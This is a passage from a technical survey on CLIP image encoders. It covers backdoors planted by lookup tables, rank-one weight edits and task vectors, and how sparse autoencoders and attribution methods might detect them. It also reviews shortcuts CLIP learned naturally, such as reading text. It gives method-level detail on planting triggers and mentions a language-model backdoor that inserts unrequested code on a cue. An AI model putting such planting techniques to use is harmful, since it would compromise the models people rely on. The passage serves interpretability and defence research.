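$$f'(x)=\begin{cases}F(v) & \text{if } s(E_l(x),k)>\epsilon\\ F(E(x)) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For ResNets, which do not cut the image into squares, Guo and colleagues treat each position of the first convolution filter as a small patch and compare the output there with the key.

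For CLIP, they used a plain grey or white square of 32 × 32 pixels in the bottom right corner. The results on ImageNet were:

| CLIP image encoder | Trigger | ASR | Clean accuracy | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | grey | 100% | 63.05% | 0.00 points |
| ViT-B/32 | white | 100% | 63.05% | 0.00 points |
| ResNet-50 | grey | 100% | 59.51% | 0.00 points |
| ResNet-50 | white | 100% | 58.14% | 1.36 points |

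The white square reduced accuracy on the ResNet-50 because some ordinary photographs are white in that corner and set off the lookup. If CLIP had classified 59.5% of those photographs correctly before, as it did overall, then about 2.3% of clean photographs matched the key. Guo and colleagues do not say why the same square did not reduce the transformer's accuracy. The transformer's key may cover the full 32 × 32 pixel square and the ResNet's key a smaller area, which more photographs would match because small white corners are more common than large ones.

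The paper compares EDT with four other attacks on ordinary image classifiers, but not with any other attacks on CLIP. The closest comparison is with the striped patch that Singh and colleagues planted in a ResNet-50 by fine-tuning. EDT with a grey square does slightly better on ASR and clean accuracy.

However, the 100% ASR is weak evidence about the encoder, because every image with the exact square in the exact place matches the key, and every match produces the cat photograph's embedding. As long as CLIP classifies that one photograph correctly, the ASR has to be 100%. Adding more artifacts is just as easy, since each one is another row in the table. With grey, green and blue squares planted together, the ASR stayed at 100% and clean accuracy did not change.

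### What a search would find behind the lookup

The stored value is $v=E(r)$, where $r$ is the cat photograph. For an image with trigger $p$, the edited encoder therefore gives

$$f'(x\oplus p)=F(E(r))=f(r)$$

From the second layer onwards, the network computes exactly what it would compute for the cat photograph, with no trace of the harbour or the grey square. The later layers may therefore hold no separate artifact feature, although Guo and colleagues did not test this. A sparse autoencoder trained on the final embeddings would show the features of one cat photograph, perhaps fur, whiskers and a sofa, for every triggered image. It could not show a direction for the square, because no information about the square reaches those embeddings.

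*BadEncoder* also moves triggered images towards one reference photograph, but it does so by training the encoder's own layers, which must therefore detect the trigger. EDT detects the trigger outside the trained weights. A search of the later layers would therefore be correct to report no artifact, and a benchmark should not count that as a miss.

Methods that study behaviour should give mixed results. Suppose someone covers a triggered harbour photograph one square at a time. Only covering the grey square changes the output, returning it to that of a harbour, so this method locates the trigger. A gradient-based method measures how the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. While the lookup has a match, the output is constant, so every gradient is zero and the map is blank. An EDT model could distinguish methods that test inputs from methods that read representations, but it can't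 show how well either would find something the encoder had learned.

The lookup also restricts the artifact's position and appearance. A trained encoder may recognise a patch that has moved, but EDT needs the trigger to line up with a grid square at the stored location. Covering every position on ViT-B/32's 7 × 7 grid would take 49 entries. A half-transparent watermark is harder to match because the photograph shows through, so the square's embedding differs between images. With a lower threshold, the lookup would match more watermarked images but also more clean ones.

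Further training can disable the lookup. On a vision transformer tested with ten kinds of object, fine-tuning the whole model reduced the ASR from 100% to zero, while fine-tuning only the last three layers left it at 100%. This is probably because full fine-tuning changes the first layer, so the trigger's new embedding no longer matches the stored key. The lookup is also extra code, so a researcher who loads only the model's weights into the standard CLIP architecture gets the original encoder back.

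Some methods still use lookups to correct models. *ReasonEdit* (2026), for example, stores corrections for vision-language models as key-value entries and retrieves them when needed, again without updating any weights.

### Rewriting one layer

To plant an artifact in the encoder itself, a researcher has to change its weights. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) shows how to do this for image classifiers, including CLIP, using a method that David Bau and colleagues developed for image generators. The method treats a layer as a memory that maps a key to a value. The key is the pattern of activity that a concept produces just before the layer, and the value is the activity just after it. In Bau's example, the edit maps the key for "dome" to the value for "tree", so the generator draws trees where it used to draw domes.

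The update is

$$W'=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}d)^{\top}$$

where $W$ holds the layer's old weights and $W'$ the new ones. The vector $d$ is the main direction of the keys to be changed, and the matrix $C$ describes which directions other inputs commonly take (it is the sum of $kk^{\top}$ over a sample of their keys). The vector $\Lambda$ is the change to the output. The method searches for the $\Lambda$ that brings the layer's output for the chosen keys as close as possible to the desired values.

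People call this a rank-one edit because the added matrix is the product of two vectors. As a result, every input receives the same change $\Lambda$, multiplied by a number that depends on the input:

$$W'k=Wk+\Lambda\,(d^{\top}C^{-1}k)$$

For a linear layer with a single key $k^*$ and value $v^*$, no search is needed. One sets $d=k^*$ and gets

$$\Lambda=\frac{v^*-Wk^*}{d^{\top}C^{-1}k^*}$$

The smallest useful example has two inputs and two outputs. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, so that every input leaves the layer unchanged, and let $C$ be the identity as well. Suppose that (1, 0) stands for a watermark and (0, 1) for a banana. The edit should send the key (1, 0) to the value (0, 1). Then $\Lambda$ is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and

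$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

| Input | Output before | Output after | Share of the change it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100% |
| (0, 1), at a right angle to it | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0% |
| (0.6, 0.8), partly similar | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | 60% |

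The edited key gets its new value, and the orthogonal key's value doesn't change. The input (0.6, 0.8) might be a photograph of a banana next to printed lettering that resembles the watermark. Its cosine similarity to the edited key is 0.6, so it receives 60% of the change. Its watermark component falls to 0, and its banana component rises from 0.8 to 1.4.

The edit therefore spreads to every input that resembles the key, in proportion to the resemblance. EDT, by contrast, has a threshold, so an input either triggers the full replacement or has no effect. If the key for a planted watermark overlaps with the keys for street signs and book covers, the signs and covers will drift towards "banana" too. Overlaying other words would reveal this, as with fine-tuned models.

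### Who pays for the edit

In real networks $C$ is not the identity, and its purpose is to protect common inputs. Suppose that ordinary images mostly produce activity along (0.6, 0.8), for instance

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}4.24&4.32\\4.32&6.76\end{pmatrix},\qquad C^{-1}d=\begin{pmatrix}0.676\\-0.432\end{pmatrix}$$

The edited key (1, 0) still maps to (0, 1). The common input (0.6, 0.8) now receives only 9% of the change instead of 60%, and comes out at about (0.51, 0.89). But the banana at (0, 1), which the previous edit left alone, receives −64% of the change and moves toward the watermark, coming out at (0.64, 0.36).

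The matrix $C$ moves the side effects from inputs that are common in the sample to inputs that are rare there. A researcher who computes $C$ from street photographs may find that the edit leaves the embeddings of street photographs intact but damages the target concept. The sample should therefore include pictures of the target and of anything that resembles the artifact. Researchers should also break down clean accuracy by class, since damage to one class in a thousand barely changes the average.

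### From removing an association to planting one

Santurkar and colleagues used the method to remove an association from CLIP. Earlier work had found that a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it makes CLIP classify various household objects as iPods, and they reproduced this on the ResNet-50 version. They then edited one layer so that the written word would have the same effect as a blank area. The edit needed only one pair of images. One version used a photograph of a teapot with a handwritten label and a copy with the label whited out. In another, they pasted the typed word onto a photograph of a can opener. The keys came from the image with the word and the values from the image with the white area.

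Both edits corrected all the errors in a relatively small test set. Fine-tuning on the same single example also corrected many of them, but less reliably. In some runs the model lost accuracy on real iPods, and in some fine-tuning accidentally planted a new shortcut, with the model associating the word "iPod" with the class of the training example.

Planting an artifact by editing would use the same formula the other way round, with keys from a photograph with a watermark and values from a copy with a banana in the same place. The mathematics is the same whether or not the association is desirable, and Santurkar and colleagues warn that direct editing could make it easier to introduce vulnerabilities. They did not try planting an artifact in CLIP.

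Their experiments on ordinary classifiers suggest that such an edit could generalise, as a backdoor must. They edited a VGG16 network to treat snow as road, using one doctored picture of a police van, and it then made fewer errors on several other kinds of vehicle in snow. The edit added only three errors on 246 ordinary ImageNet pictures that contained snow. In a larger trial, editing with three examples from one class often reduced the error rate on other classes by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning on the same examples usually caused more errors on those other classes than it fixed.

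These edits are probably easier than linking a watermark to a banana, though. Snow on a road plays much the same part in a picture as bare asphalt, and so do wooden wheels, which were also tested, and ordinary ones. A watermark and a banana have nothing in common, so linking them requires a larger change, which is more likely to affect the model's output on other inputs.

The choice of value also determines what can still be detected. In the example with two inputs, the edited layer gives the watermark and the banana the same output, (0, 1), so they can't be distinguished from this output alone. EDT has the same problem on a larger scale. The problem is less severe in transformers and ResNets, where some trace of the watermark may survive through connections that carry activity past a layer and add it back afterwards.

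A better choice for a test is to add the banana and keep the watermark. Setting the value to (1, 1) gives $\Lambda$ = (0, 1) and

$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Now the watermark comes out as (1, 1), a banana as (0, 1) and the mixed input as (0.6, 1.4). The later layers receive information about both the watermark and the banana, so a sparse autoencoder might find a direction for each. The answer key could also include the planted direction and the layer it comes from, which neither poisoning nor fine-tuning can provide.

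Editing might also make it possible to test a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model without retraining it. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on CLIP's original image embeddings and applied it to a model they had fine-tuned as a classifier. The share of variation that the autoencoder failed to reproduce rose from 0.22 to 1.28, which is worse than reconstructing nothing, and only 19% of the original features survived. A fine-tuned test model may therefore need its own autoencoder. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned far more gently, so their models may have drifted less, and editing one layer may cause even less drift. Both guesses still need to be tested.

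### What recent edits of CLIP do instead

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no weight edit that plants a visible artifact in CLIP, though one may exist. Researchers do change CLIP's weights and internal activity by calculation, but the published methods act on every image, start from an association that fine-tuning has already planted, or respond to something other than a visible pattern.

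*TowerBridge* (Alomari, Atabuzzaman and Thomas, 2026) edits the last layer of both encoders to improve image search. It takes the quarter of directions in which wrong matches agree more than right ones, shrinks them by 10%, and then applies a smaller second correction. This improved retrieval on all 21 CLIP checkpoints tested, and ImageNet accuracy never fell by more than half a point. A calculated edit can therefore change which captions CLIP prefers with little effect on the rest of the model. But this edit rescales directions the model already has, and it applies to all images equally, so no pattern triggers it.

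Interventions with sparse autoencoders have the same limitation. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) sets a chosen feature to a fixed strength while the encoder runs. Of 12,000 features examined in one layer, 1,322 could steer the output noticeably, and about 100 could push all the probability onto a single concept. Turning up one of these features makes the encoder match every picture to "dragon", whether or not the picture has a watermark. The paper also suppresses spurious features by turning them down. *TEVI* (2026) uses an autoencoder to edit image embeddings according to a text, to match images and captions better.

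One could make such an intervention conditional by turning up the banana feature in proportion to the watermark feature. If $h_w(x)$ is the activity of the watermark feature on image $x$, $n_b$ the direction of the banana feature and $\gamma$ a chosen strength, the edit would add

$$\gamma\,h_w(x)\,n_b$$

to the activity of the layer. This resembles the rank-one edit that keeps the watermark, with one improvement. A feature in a sparse autoencoder is usually zero on most images, so a partly similar input such as (0.6, 0.8) might receive nothing instead of 60%. The drawback is that it would be a poor test of the autoencoder that supplied the two features, because the artifact would consist of directions that are already in its dictionary. A different autoencoder, trained separately, would be a fairer subject.

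An autoencoder inserted into a model can also carry a planted behaviour. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) changed only an autoencoder's decoder, the half that turns features back into activity, and inserted the autoencoder into otherwise unchanged language models. The models then added unrequested code to their answers, in some versions only when the prompt contained a cue. The autoencoder is an added component, like EDT's lookup, and the experiments do not include CLIP.

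Task arithmetic comes closer, because it does put a planted association into CLIP's existing weights. It subtracts the weights of a pretrained model from those of a fine-tuned copy and calls the difference a task vector. Adding the vector to another copy of the pretrained model transfers what the fine-tuning taught:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{pre}}+\lambda\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}}-\theta_{\text{pre}})$$

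where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength. *BADTV* (2025) demonstrates backdoors in such vectors mainly on CLIP, and *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) studies them in CLIP's image encoder. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) writes the poisoned vector as the sum of a clean part and a backdoor part. In this approach the association comes from fine-tuning on images with the trigger, and the arithmetic only moves it from one model to another.

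The arithmetic could still be useful for building tests. A researcher could fine-tune one copy of CLIP on pairs with the trigger and a second copy on the same pairs without it, then take the difference between their weights. Adding a tenth, a half or all of this difference to the second copy ($\lambda$ = 0.1, 0.5 or 1) would give a series of models with increasingly strong artifacts. The ASR may not rise in proportion to $\lambda$, so the researcher would have to measure it for each model, but could then use the series to find how weak an artifact can get before a method stops detecting it.

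The nearest thing to a planted artifact by weight editing is a defence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*, wanted to detect adversarial images, which carry a faint perturbation designed to make CLIP misclassify them. They edited one layer of CLIP's vision transformer so that such a perturbation would produce a strong signal in a direction of their choosing. Their update is

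$$\Delta W=\frac{y\,t^{\top}}{\lVert t\rVert^2}$$

where $t$ is the trigger direction and $y$ the signal. It satisfies $\Delta W\,t=y$, so the edit adds the signal to whatever the layer already produced, as in the version of the small example that keeps the watermark.

To obtain $t$, they averaged the shift in activity between 1,000 clean images and their perturbed copies. They kept only the 256 directions where clean images have the least activity, and divided the shift along each by the squared clean activity there. This is the earlier formula's $C^{-1}d$ restricted to those directions, and it is likewise meant to leave ordinary images unaffected. They set the length of $t$ to 5 and that of $y$ to 40, so each unit of activity along $t$ adds 8 units along $y$. Before the edit, the readings for clean and perturbed images largely overlapped. Afterwards, the clean readings stayed near zero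 and the perturbed ones moved far away.

Wang and colleagues derive $y$ from the text embedding of "a white teapot", so the signal is meant to carry that meaning. But they read the signal directly from the edited layer and do not report how many perturbed images CLIP then classified as teapots. Results hardly changed when they replaced the teapot with a red sports car, a wooden chair or a cute cat. They had also reduced the text direction to the 32 quietest output directions, which may have removed most of its meaning. The experiment shows that a calculated edit can make CLIP's image encoder respond to a chosen trigger, but it does not establish whether that response can represent a concept.

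The trigger is an average shift in activity, not an artifact. The shift is caused by perturbations of at most 1 out of 255 brightness levels per pixel, which a person cannot see. Average clean accuracy over 16 datasets fell from 63.6% to 61.1%, but this drop includes the effect of the correction step that the defence applies to images it flags, some by mistake, so the effect of the edit alone on accuracy is unknown.

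This method could be adapted to plant an artifact by taking the shift from pairs of photographs with and without a watermark, and the signal from the difference in activity between banana photographs and others at the same layer. Wang and colleagues cite similar methods for editing backdoors into language models and text-to-image models, so the idea is plausible. It could fail on CLIP if the added signal has little effect on the later layers or if the watermark's shift varies too much from photograph to photograph. The choice of layer may matter a lot, since the defence worked best at layer 6 and considerably worse at earlier and later ones.

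## Artifacts that CLIP models learned on their own

Researchers chose the trigger and the target concept for every plant described so far. Whether such plants are fair substitutes for natural artifacts depends on what natural artifacts look like. Several groups have documented natural artifacts in CLIP models that nobody had tampered with. Most involve text in the picture, while others involve people, a reddish tint and a birthday cake.

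### Captions that repeat the text in the picture

The caption of a book cover is often the book's title, which is also printed on the cover. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) measured how common such captions are by running text-recognition software on the images of two public datasets and comparing the words it found with the captions. The datasets were LAION-2B, which the open-source project OpenCLIP uses to train versions of CLIP, and CC12M.

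| | LAION-2B | CC12M |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 1.99 billion | 9.2 million |
| Images that contain text | 54.6% | 37.1% |
| Caption words also visible in the image, exact matches | 15.4% | 6.2% |
| The same, allowing for small misreadings | 30.5% | 16.8% |

In LAION-2B, 664 million images share at least one word with their caption. That is 33% of all the images and 61% of those that contain text. (The paper's introduction puts the share above 90%, which does not fit these counts.)

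LAION's selection of image-caption pairs may explain part of the difference between the datasets. LAION kept a pair only if OpenAI's CLIP gave its image and caption a similarity of at least 0.28, whereas CC12M was filtered with fixed rules and without CLIP. Lin and colleagues tested whether LAION's filter favours text by painting over words in the images. Covering the words that also appear in the caption lowered the average similarity from 0.336 to 0.299, while covering similar areas in random places lowered it only to 0.334. OpenAI's CLIP already responded to text, so pairs with matching text were more likely to pass the filter into the training data for later models.

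### Why image-text matching rewards reading

If a batch of 1,024 pairs contains 40 book covers, an encoder that recognises only that an image shows a book can narrow its caption down to 40 candidates. The right caption then gets a probability of at most 1/40, so the loss for that image is at least log 40, or 3.69, however well the encoder recognises books. An encoder that can read the title can bring the probability close to 1 and the loss close to zero.

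In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) also attribute CLIP's strong response to text and faces to the fact that identifying details help match an image with its caption. Printed words, like the unique digits that Bleeker and colleagues added to photographs, can distinguish one banana caption from another, whereas a patch planted for "banana" cannot. (The journal version of the Kauffmann paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.)

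Lin and colleagues tested the effect of such captions by training CLIP models on different selections of 3 million pairs from LAION-2B, with the same settings each time:

| Training pairs | ImageNet accuracy, ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy, ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 20.4% | 13.1% |
| No text in the images | 22.8% | 16.2% |
| Text in every image | 7.1% | 5.2% |
| Text in every image, no caption word repeats it | 19.3% | 13.2% |
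| Text in every image, at least 30% of caption words repeat it | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| Text in every image, all caption words repeat it | 1.2% | 1.3% |

Text in the images did little harm when the captions were about something else, but the models hardly learned to recognise objects when the captions repeated the text. The captions may not account for the entire drop, because the selections also differ in other ways. For example, an image with its whole caption printed on it is more likely to be a poster or a slide than a photograph of an object.

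The same study measured reading directly, as the average similarity between a picture of a printed word and the word itself. This was 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for OpenCLIP's LAION-2B model. It was 0.163 for a model that Lin and colleagues trained on 107 million LAION pairs whose images had no detected text, and 0.268 for one trained on an unfiltered pool of 128 million pairs. Similarities from separately trained models are only roughly comparable, and a baseline with mismatched words would be needed to tell how well the filtered model can still read. Still, the order of the four models is what we would expect if CLIP learns to read from captions that repeat visible text.

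Reading the text in an image can be useful. Captions for photos of shop fronts are often about the name on the front, and BLIP, another image-text model, answered more questions about text in pictures correctly after pretraining on images with text (19.1% instead of 15.4%). Reading becomes a shortcut when the text predicts the caption but the task is about the object.

### Splitting a similarity into pairs of features

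To find out what CLIP relies on when it treats two images as similar, Kauffmann and colleagues used a method called BiLRP. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which takes one output of a network, divides it among the neurons of the layer below according to their contributions, and repeats this down to the pixels. BiLRP applies LRP to every coordinate $f_k$ of both image embeddings and multiplies the results:

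$$\mathrm{BiLRP}=\sum_k \mathrm{LRP}\big(f_k(x)\big)\otimes \mathrm{LRP}\big(f_k(x')\big)$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means that each region of image $x$ is paired with each region of image $x'$. The scores of all the pairs add up to the dot product of the two embeddings.

A small invented case has two photographs of trucks, each with a logo, and embeddings of only two coordinates. The first photograph has the embedding (2, 1), where LRP traces the 2 to the logo and the 1 to the truck. The second has (1.5, 1). Here LRP traces 1 of the 1.5 to the logo and 0.5 to the truck, and all of the second coordinate to the truck. The similarity is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 4, and BiLRP divides it like this:

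| | Logo in photograph 2 | Truck in photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logo in photograph 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Truck in photograph 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two logos contribute half of the similarity, and the two trucks contribute a quarter. An ordinary heat map of one image could show that the logo matters, but not that it matters because the other image also has one.

On two real photographs of garbage trucks, BiLRP showed that OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP relied on a text logo in the lower left corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn from images without captions, relied on the trucks.

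### A logo on every truck

To measure how much the logo matters, Kauffmann and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on each model's embeddings to distinguish eight ImageNet truck classes. They tested the classifiers on the original photographs and on copies with a logo inserted.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, logo on every image |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| CLIP without its most text-responsive channels | 85.2% | 85.0% |
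| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Supervised network | 83.8% | 83.2% |

CLIP lost 4.5 points. If garbage trucks became no harder to recognise, the other seven classes lost at least 5.1 points on average. By comparison, a planted patch with an ASR of 95% would change the predicted class of nearly every image in those seven classes. The channels removed in the second row come from an early layer of the encoder, and CLIP lost no points on the original photographs without them.

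This shortcut comes partly from the classifier. CLIP represents the logo strongly, but the classifier learned to associate logos with garbage trucks from labelled ImageNet photographs. A classifier trained on different truck photographs might have ignored logos.

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that such shortcuts come more from the learning method than from the data, since models trained in other ways relied on the truck itself. The training comparison by Lin and colleagues suggests that the data matter, since CLIP reads less well when its training images contain no text. These findings are compatible because the contrastive loss rewards any detail that identifies the caption, and web data contain many printed words.

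CLIP also represents some features other than text too strongly. BiLRP showed that, in photographs of fish, CLIP responded to people's faces and hardly to the fish. CLIP's accuracy on 16 fish classes fell from 86.5% to 83.8% on a rebalanced test set in which every photograph contained a person. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which also focused on people, lost 3.6 and 7.5 points.

### An X-ray classifier with a hidden weakness

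PubMedCLIP is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology images and their captions. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a classifier on its embeddings to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Their data combined 2,597 negative images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 342 positive and 193 negative images from a collection on GitHub. The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on positive and negative images, was 88.6%.

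That figure combines very different results from the two sources. The classifier got every NIH image right but labeled 40% of the COVID-negative GitHub images positive. BiLRP attributed much of the similarity between pairs of positive images to text-like annotations on the scans, which may explain these false positives.

The 40% is imprecise because the test set contained only 25 negative GitHub images, of which the classifier got 10 wrong. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 59%. The 88.6% is also less impressive than it looks, because all 70 positive test images came from GitHub but only 25 of the 70 negative ones did. A classifier that recognised only the source and called every GitHub image positive would have a balanced accuracy of 82.1%.

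The actual classifier did better than that, so it must have used something besides the source. It is less clear how much of its error came from the annotations, because any other property that differs between the two collections, such as contrast or cropping, could have had the same effect. Testing the classifier on scans with the annotations painted over would help separate these causes.

### A birthday cake in CC3M

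While using an outlier detector to look for poisoned pairs, Huang and colleagues found 798 very similar images in CC3M with the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These images make up about 0.03% of the dataset, and there are more than three times as many of them as there were pairs in the group's own planted-patch attack. Huang and colleagues suspected that the repetition had accidentally created a backdoor.

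To test this, they searched for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$ that would make any photograph match the cake caption $t$. In the notation used earlier, where $x'$ is the photograph with the pattern added, the search minimises

$$-s\big(f(x'),g(t)\big)+\alpha\lVert m\rVert_1+\beta\big(\mathrm{TV}(m)+\mathrm{TV}(\Delta)\big)$$

The first term raises the similarity to the caption. The paper prints this term without the minus sign, which would push the photographs away from the caption. The second term keeps the mask small, and the total variation (TV) keeps the mask and the pattern smooth. After 250 steps, the recovered pattern had an ASR of 92.38% on the group's own CC3M model and 98.92% on a ResNet-50 released by OpenCLIP.

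A high ASR proves that the pattern works, but not that the 798 images are the reason, because optimisation can also find effective patterns that no data planted. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and ran the same search twice for "great white shark", starting from random colours. Those patterns reached 45.37% and 13.09%. Because the figures for the cake were much higher, they concluded that it was a real backdoor.

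The comparison is not quite fair, for two reasons:

- The cake search started from one of the cake images, with the mask fully opaque. At the first step, every test photograph was therefore a complete picture of the cake, and the search only had to shrink it without losing the match. The shark searches had to discover a shark from nothing.
- ImageNet has no class for birthday cakes, so the cake caption presumably competed with class names that describe other things. The shark had to beat "hammerhead" and "tiger shark".

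The 45.37% result also shows that this kind of search can find a pattern that captures nearly half of all photographs, even though nobody is known to have planted it.

The result for the OpenCLIP model adds less evidence than it seems to, because OpenCLIP trained that model on CC12M, whereas the count of 798 comes from CC3M. CC12M may contain the same images, but the caption is also accurate, so a competent encoder might respond to a picture of a cake because it has learned what cakes look like. To settle the question, one could train a second CC3M model without the 798 pairs and repeat the search from the same cake image. If the ASR stayed above 90%, the repeated images would not be the cause.

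For now, the cake is a plausible accidental backdoor. A feature-finding method tested on a model trained on CC3M may likewise find a strong association that is not on the list of planted artifacts.

### Strong components without a matching name

The birthday cake came to light because its images looked unusual to an outlier detector. Dreyer and colleagues looked inside the encoder instead, at the components that a sparse autoencoder extracts from CLIP's embeddings. They flag component $j$ if it meets two conditions:

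$$R_j(x,t)\ge\tau_{\text{rel}},\qquad s_j(t)\le\tau_{\text{align}}$$

The relevance $R_j$ is how much the similarity $y$ between image $x$ and text $t$ would fall if the component were switched off. It is estimated as $a_j\,\partial y/\partial a_j$, the component's activity $a_j$ times the gradient of $y$ with respect to that activity. The alignment $s_j$ measures how well a label describes the images that activate the component most. It is the similarity of those images' average embedding to the label, minus that embedding's similarity to an empty text. The two thresholds $\tau$ are set by hand.

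Suppose one component responds to watermarks, and switching it off lowers a photograph's similarity to "banana" from 0.25 to 0.20. The images that activate it most show many different things, so no single object name fits them all. The component is relevant and poorly aligned, so the rule flags it.

Dreyer and colleagues applied the idea to a large CLIP model (ViT-L/14), replacing relevance with activity, which does not depend on a particular text. They selected components that had an average activity above 3.0 on their 20 strongest images and fit poorly with the class names of ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. These included components for watermarks, printed captions, the letter O or digit 0, car logos and electronics brands. A method of this kind can thus find natural artifacts without a predefined list.

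Flagged components still need checking. The same search returned clip art, video-game graphics and US states, which are unexpected only because ImageNet has no class for them. Also, when Dreyer and colleagues switched components off one by one, some of the most active ones seemed to contribute nothing to the output.

A separate rule looks for errors. For each ImageNet class, it records how relevant every component usually is on true images of the class. It then examines other images that CLIP wrongly matches to the class with high confidence, and flags any component whose relevance lies more than three standard deviations above its usual value. After checking the results by hand, Dreyer and colleagues list these failures for a ViT-B/16:

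| Type of failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| Words with two meanings, such as "crane" | 76 |
| Compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat" | 78 |
| Text in the image | 21 |
| Spurious visual correlations | 57 |

Two thirds of the cases come from ambiguous language rather than artifacts. It is unclear whether the 57 spurious correlations include the 50 that the benchmark took from an earlier catalogue.

Better prompts help with some of these failures. Dreyer and colleagues measured the probability that a true image of the class scores higher than a misleading one. Using fuller class names and sentence templates together raised this probability by 0.117 for text in images but left it unchanged for spurious correlations. The effect of a natural text artifact therefore depends partly on the wording of the prompt, so a comparison with a planted artifact should use the same prompts for both.

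### Red skin and melanoma

Dreyer and colleagues also used the method to find a shortcut in a linear melanoma classifier that they trained on the embeddings of WhyLesion-CLIP, a CLIP model for skin images. Two of the most influential components responded to red or pink backgrounds, and the classifier treated redness as evidence against melanoma.

Doubling the red channel of the test images lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised accuracy on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%, as one would expect if redness pushes every decision towards "not melanoma". Doubling the red is a drastic change, though, and ordinary variation in skin colour or lighting would probably have a smaller effect.

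Dreyer and colleagues reduced the classifier's reliance on redness without changing CLIP. They found a direction for redness by subtracting the average embedding of images with little red from that of very red images. They then shifted each training embedding by a random amount along this direction, which made redness a less reliable clue, and retrained the classifier. It lost about 5 points on reddened melanomas instead of about 21.

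As with the truck logos, the false association came from the classifier, which used a feature the encoder supplied. Redness is useful information about skin, so an encoder that ignored it would be worse. Searching the encoder alone could find the redness component, but not show that a later classifier would misuse it.

### Switching features off

Joseph and colleagues tested whether suppressing such features makes CLIP itself more reliable. They used autoencoders with 49,152 features, trained on the layers of a ViT-B/32. To find the features behind a known shortcut, they divided the training images into those with the suspicious attribute, $D_A$, and those without it, $D_{\bar A}$. They selected every feature $j$ whose average activity $h_j$ differed by more than a threshold $\tau$:

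$$\underset{x\in D_A}{\mathrm{mean}}\;h_j(x)>\underset{x\in D_{\bar A}}{\mathrm{mean}}\;h_j(x)+\tau$$

They then set these features to zero while CLIP ran. One test was to classify celebrity portraits as male or female regardless of blond hair (CelebA). Another was to tell water birds from land birds on mismatched backgrounds (Waterbirds). They measured worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any combination of class and attribute.

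| Task | Worst group, unmodified | Worst group, best layer | Best layer when other groups may lose up to 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.78% | 81.11% | 86.67% |
| Waterbirds | 22.43% | 24.61% | 36.6% |

The gains in the third column are small. The CelebA figures are all multiples of 1/180, which suggests that the group has 180 portraits and the improvement is about six of them. These figures are also the best from twelve layers and several autoencoders, and picking the best favours lucky results. On Waterbirds, CLIP still misclassified about three quarters of the worst group.

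Suppressing features worked better against text. Joseph and colleagues wrote misleading words on ImageNet photographs, found the features that responded, and added others that pointed in similar directions. Removing these 495 features, about 1% of the dictionary, raised accuracy on three collections of photographs with misleading text from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by only 0.7 points.

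The count of 495 features roughly indicates how widely reading is spread across CLIP's features. It is imprecise because some of the added features may have little to do with text, and because a larger dictionary tends to divide one property among more features. Even so, a method for finding CLIP's text shortcut in this dictionary would need to identify a large family of features rather than just one.

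### How the natural cases differ

The cases vary in how often the pattern occurs in the training data, how many forms it can take and how many concepts it affects.

| Case | Frequency | Breadth of the pattern | Concepts affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in images | a third of LAION-2B pairs share a word | any legible word, anywhere | potentially any concept with a name |
| People in fish photographs | not measured | people, and faces in particular | 16 kinds of fish |
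| Logos on trucks | not measured | text logos | mainly garbage trucks |
| Annotations on X-rays | not measured | text-like marks | one diagnosis |
| Reddish skin | not measured | a tint of any strength | one diagnosis |
| Birthday cake | 0.03% of CC3M | nearly identical images | one caption |

A planted patch most closely resembles the birthday cake, since it is rare, looks the same every time and points to one concept. It is least like the text CLIP has learned to read, which is common, varies widely in appearance and points to a different concept for each word. Imitating reading more closely would require many different marks, each with its own target, and the planted models with three triggers are only a small step in that direction.

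The logos, annotations and reddish skin lie between these extremes, and they suggest a test that would take much less compute. In each case, the encoder already represented the pattern, and labelled data connected it to the wrong class. A researcher could reproduce this by leaving CLIP unchanged, adding a watermark to the labelled photographs of one class and fitting a linear probe to their embeddings. The answer key would then describe the probe, and a feature-finding method would have to explain the encoder and the probe together.

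## How closely planted representations resemble learned shortcuts

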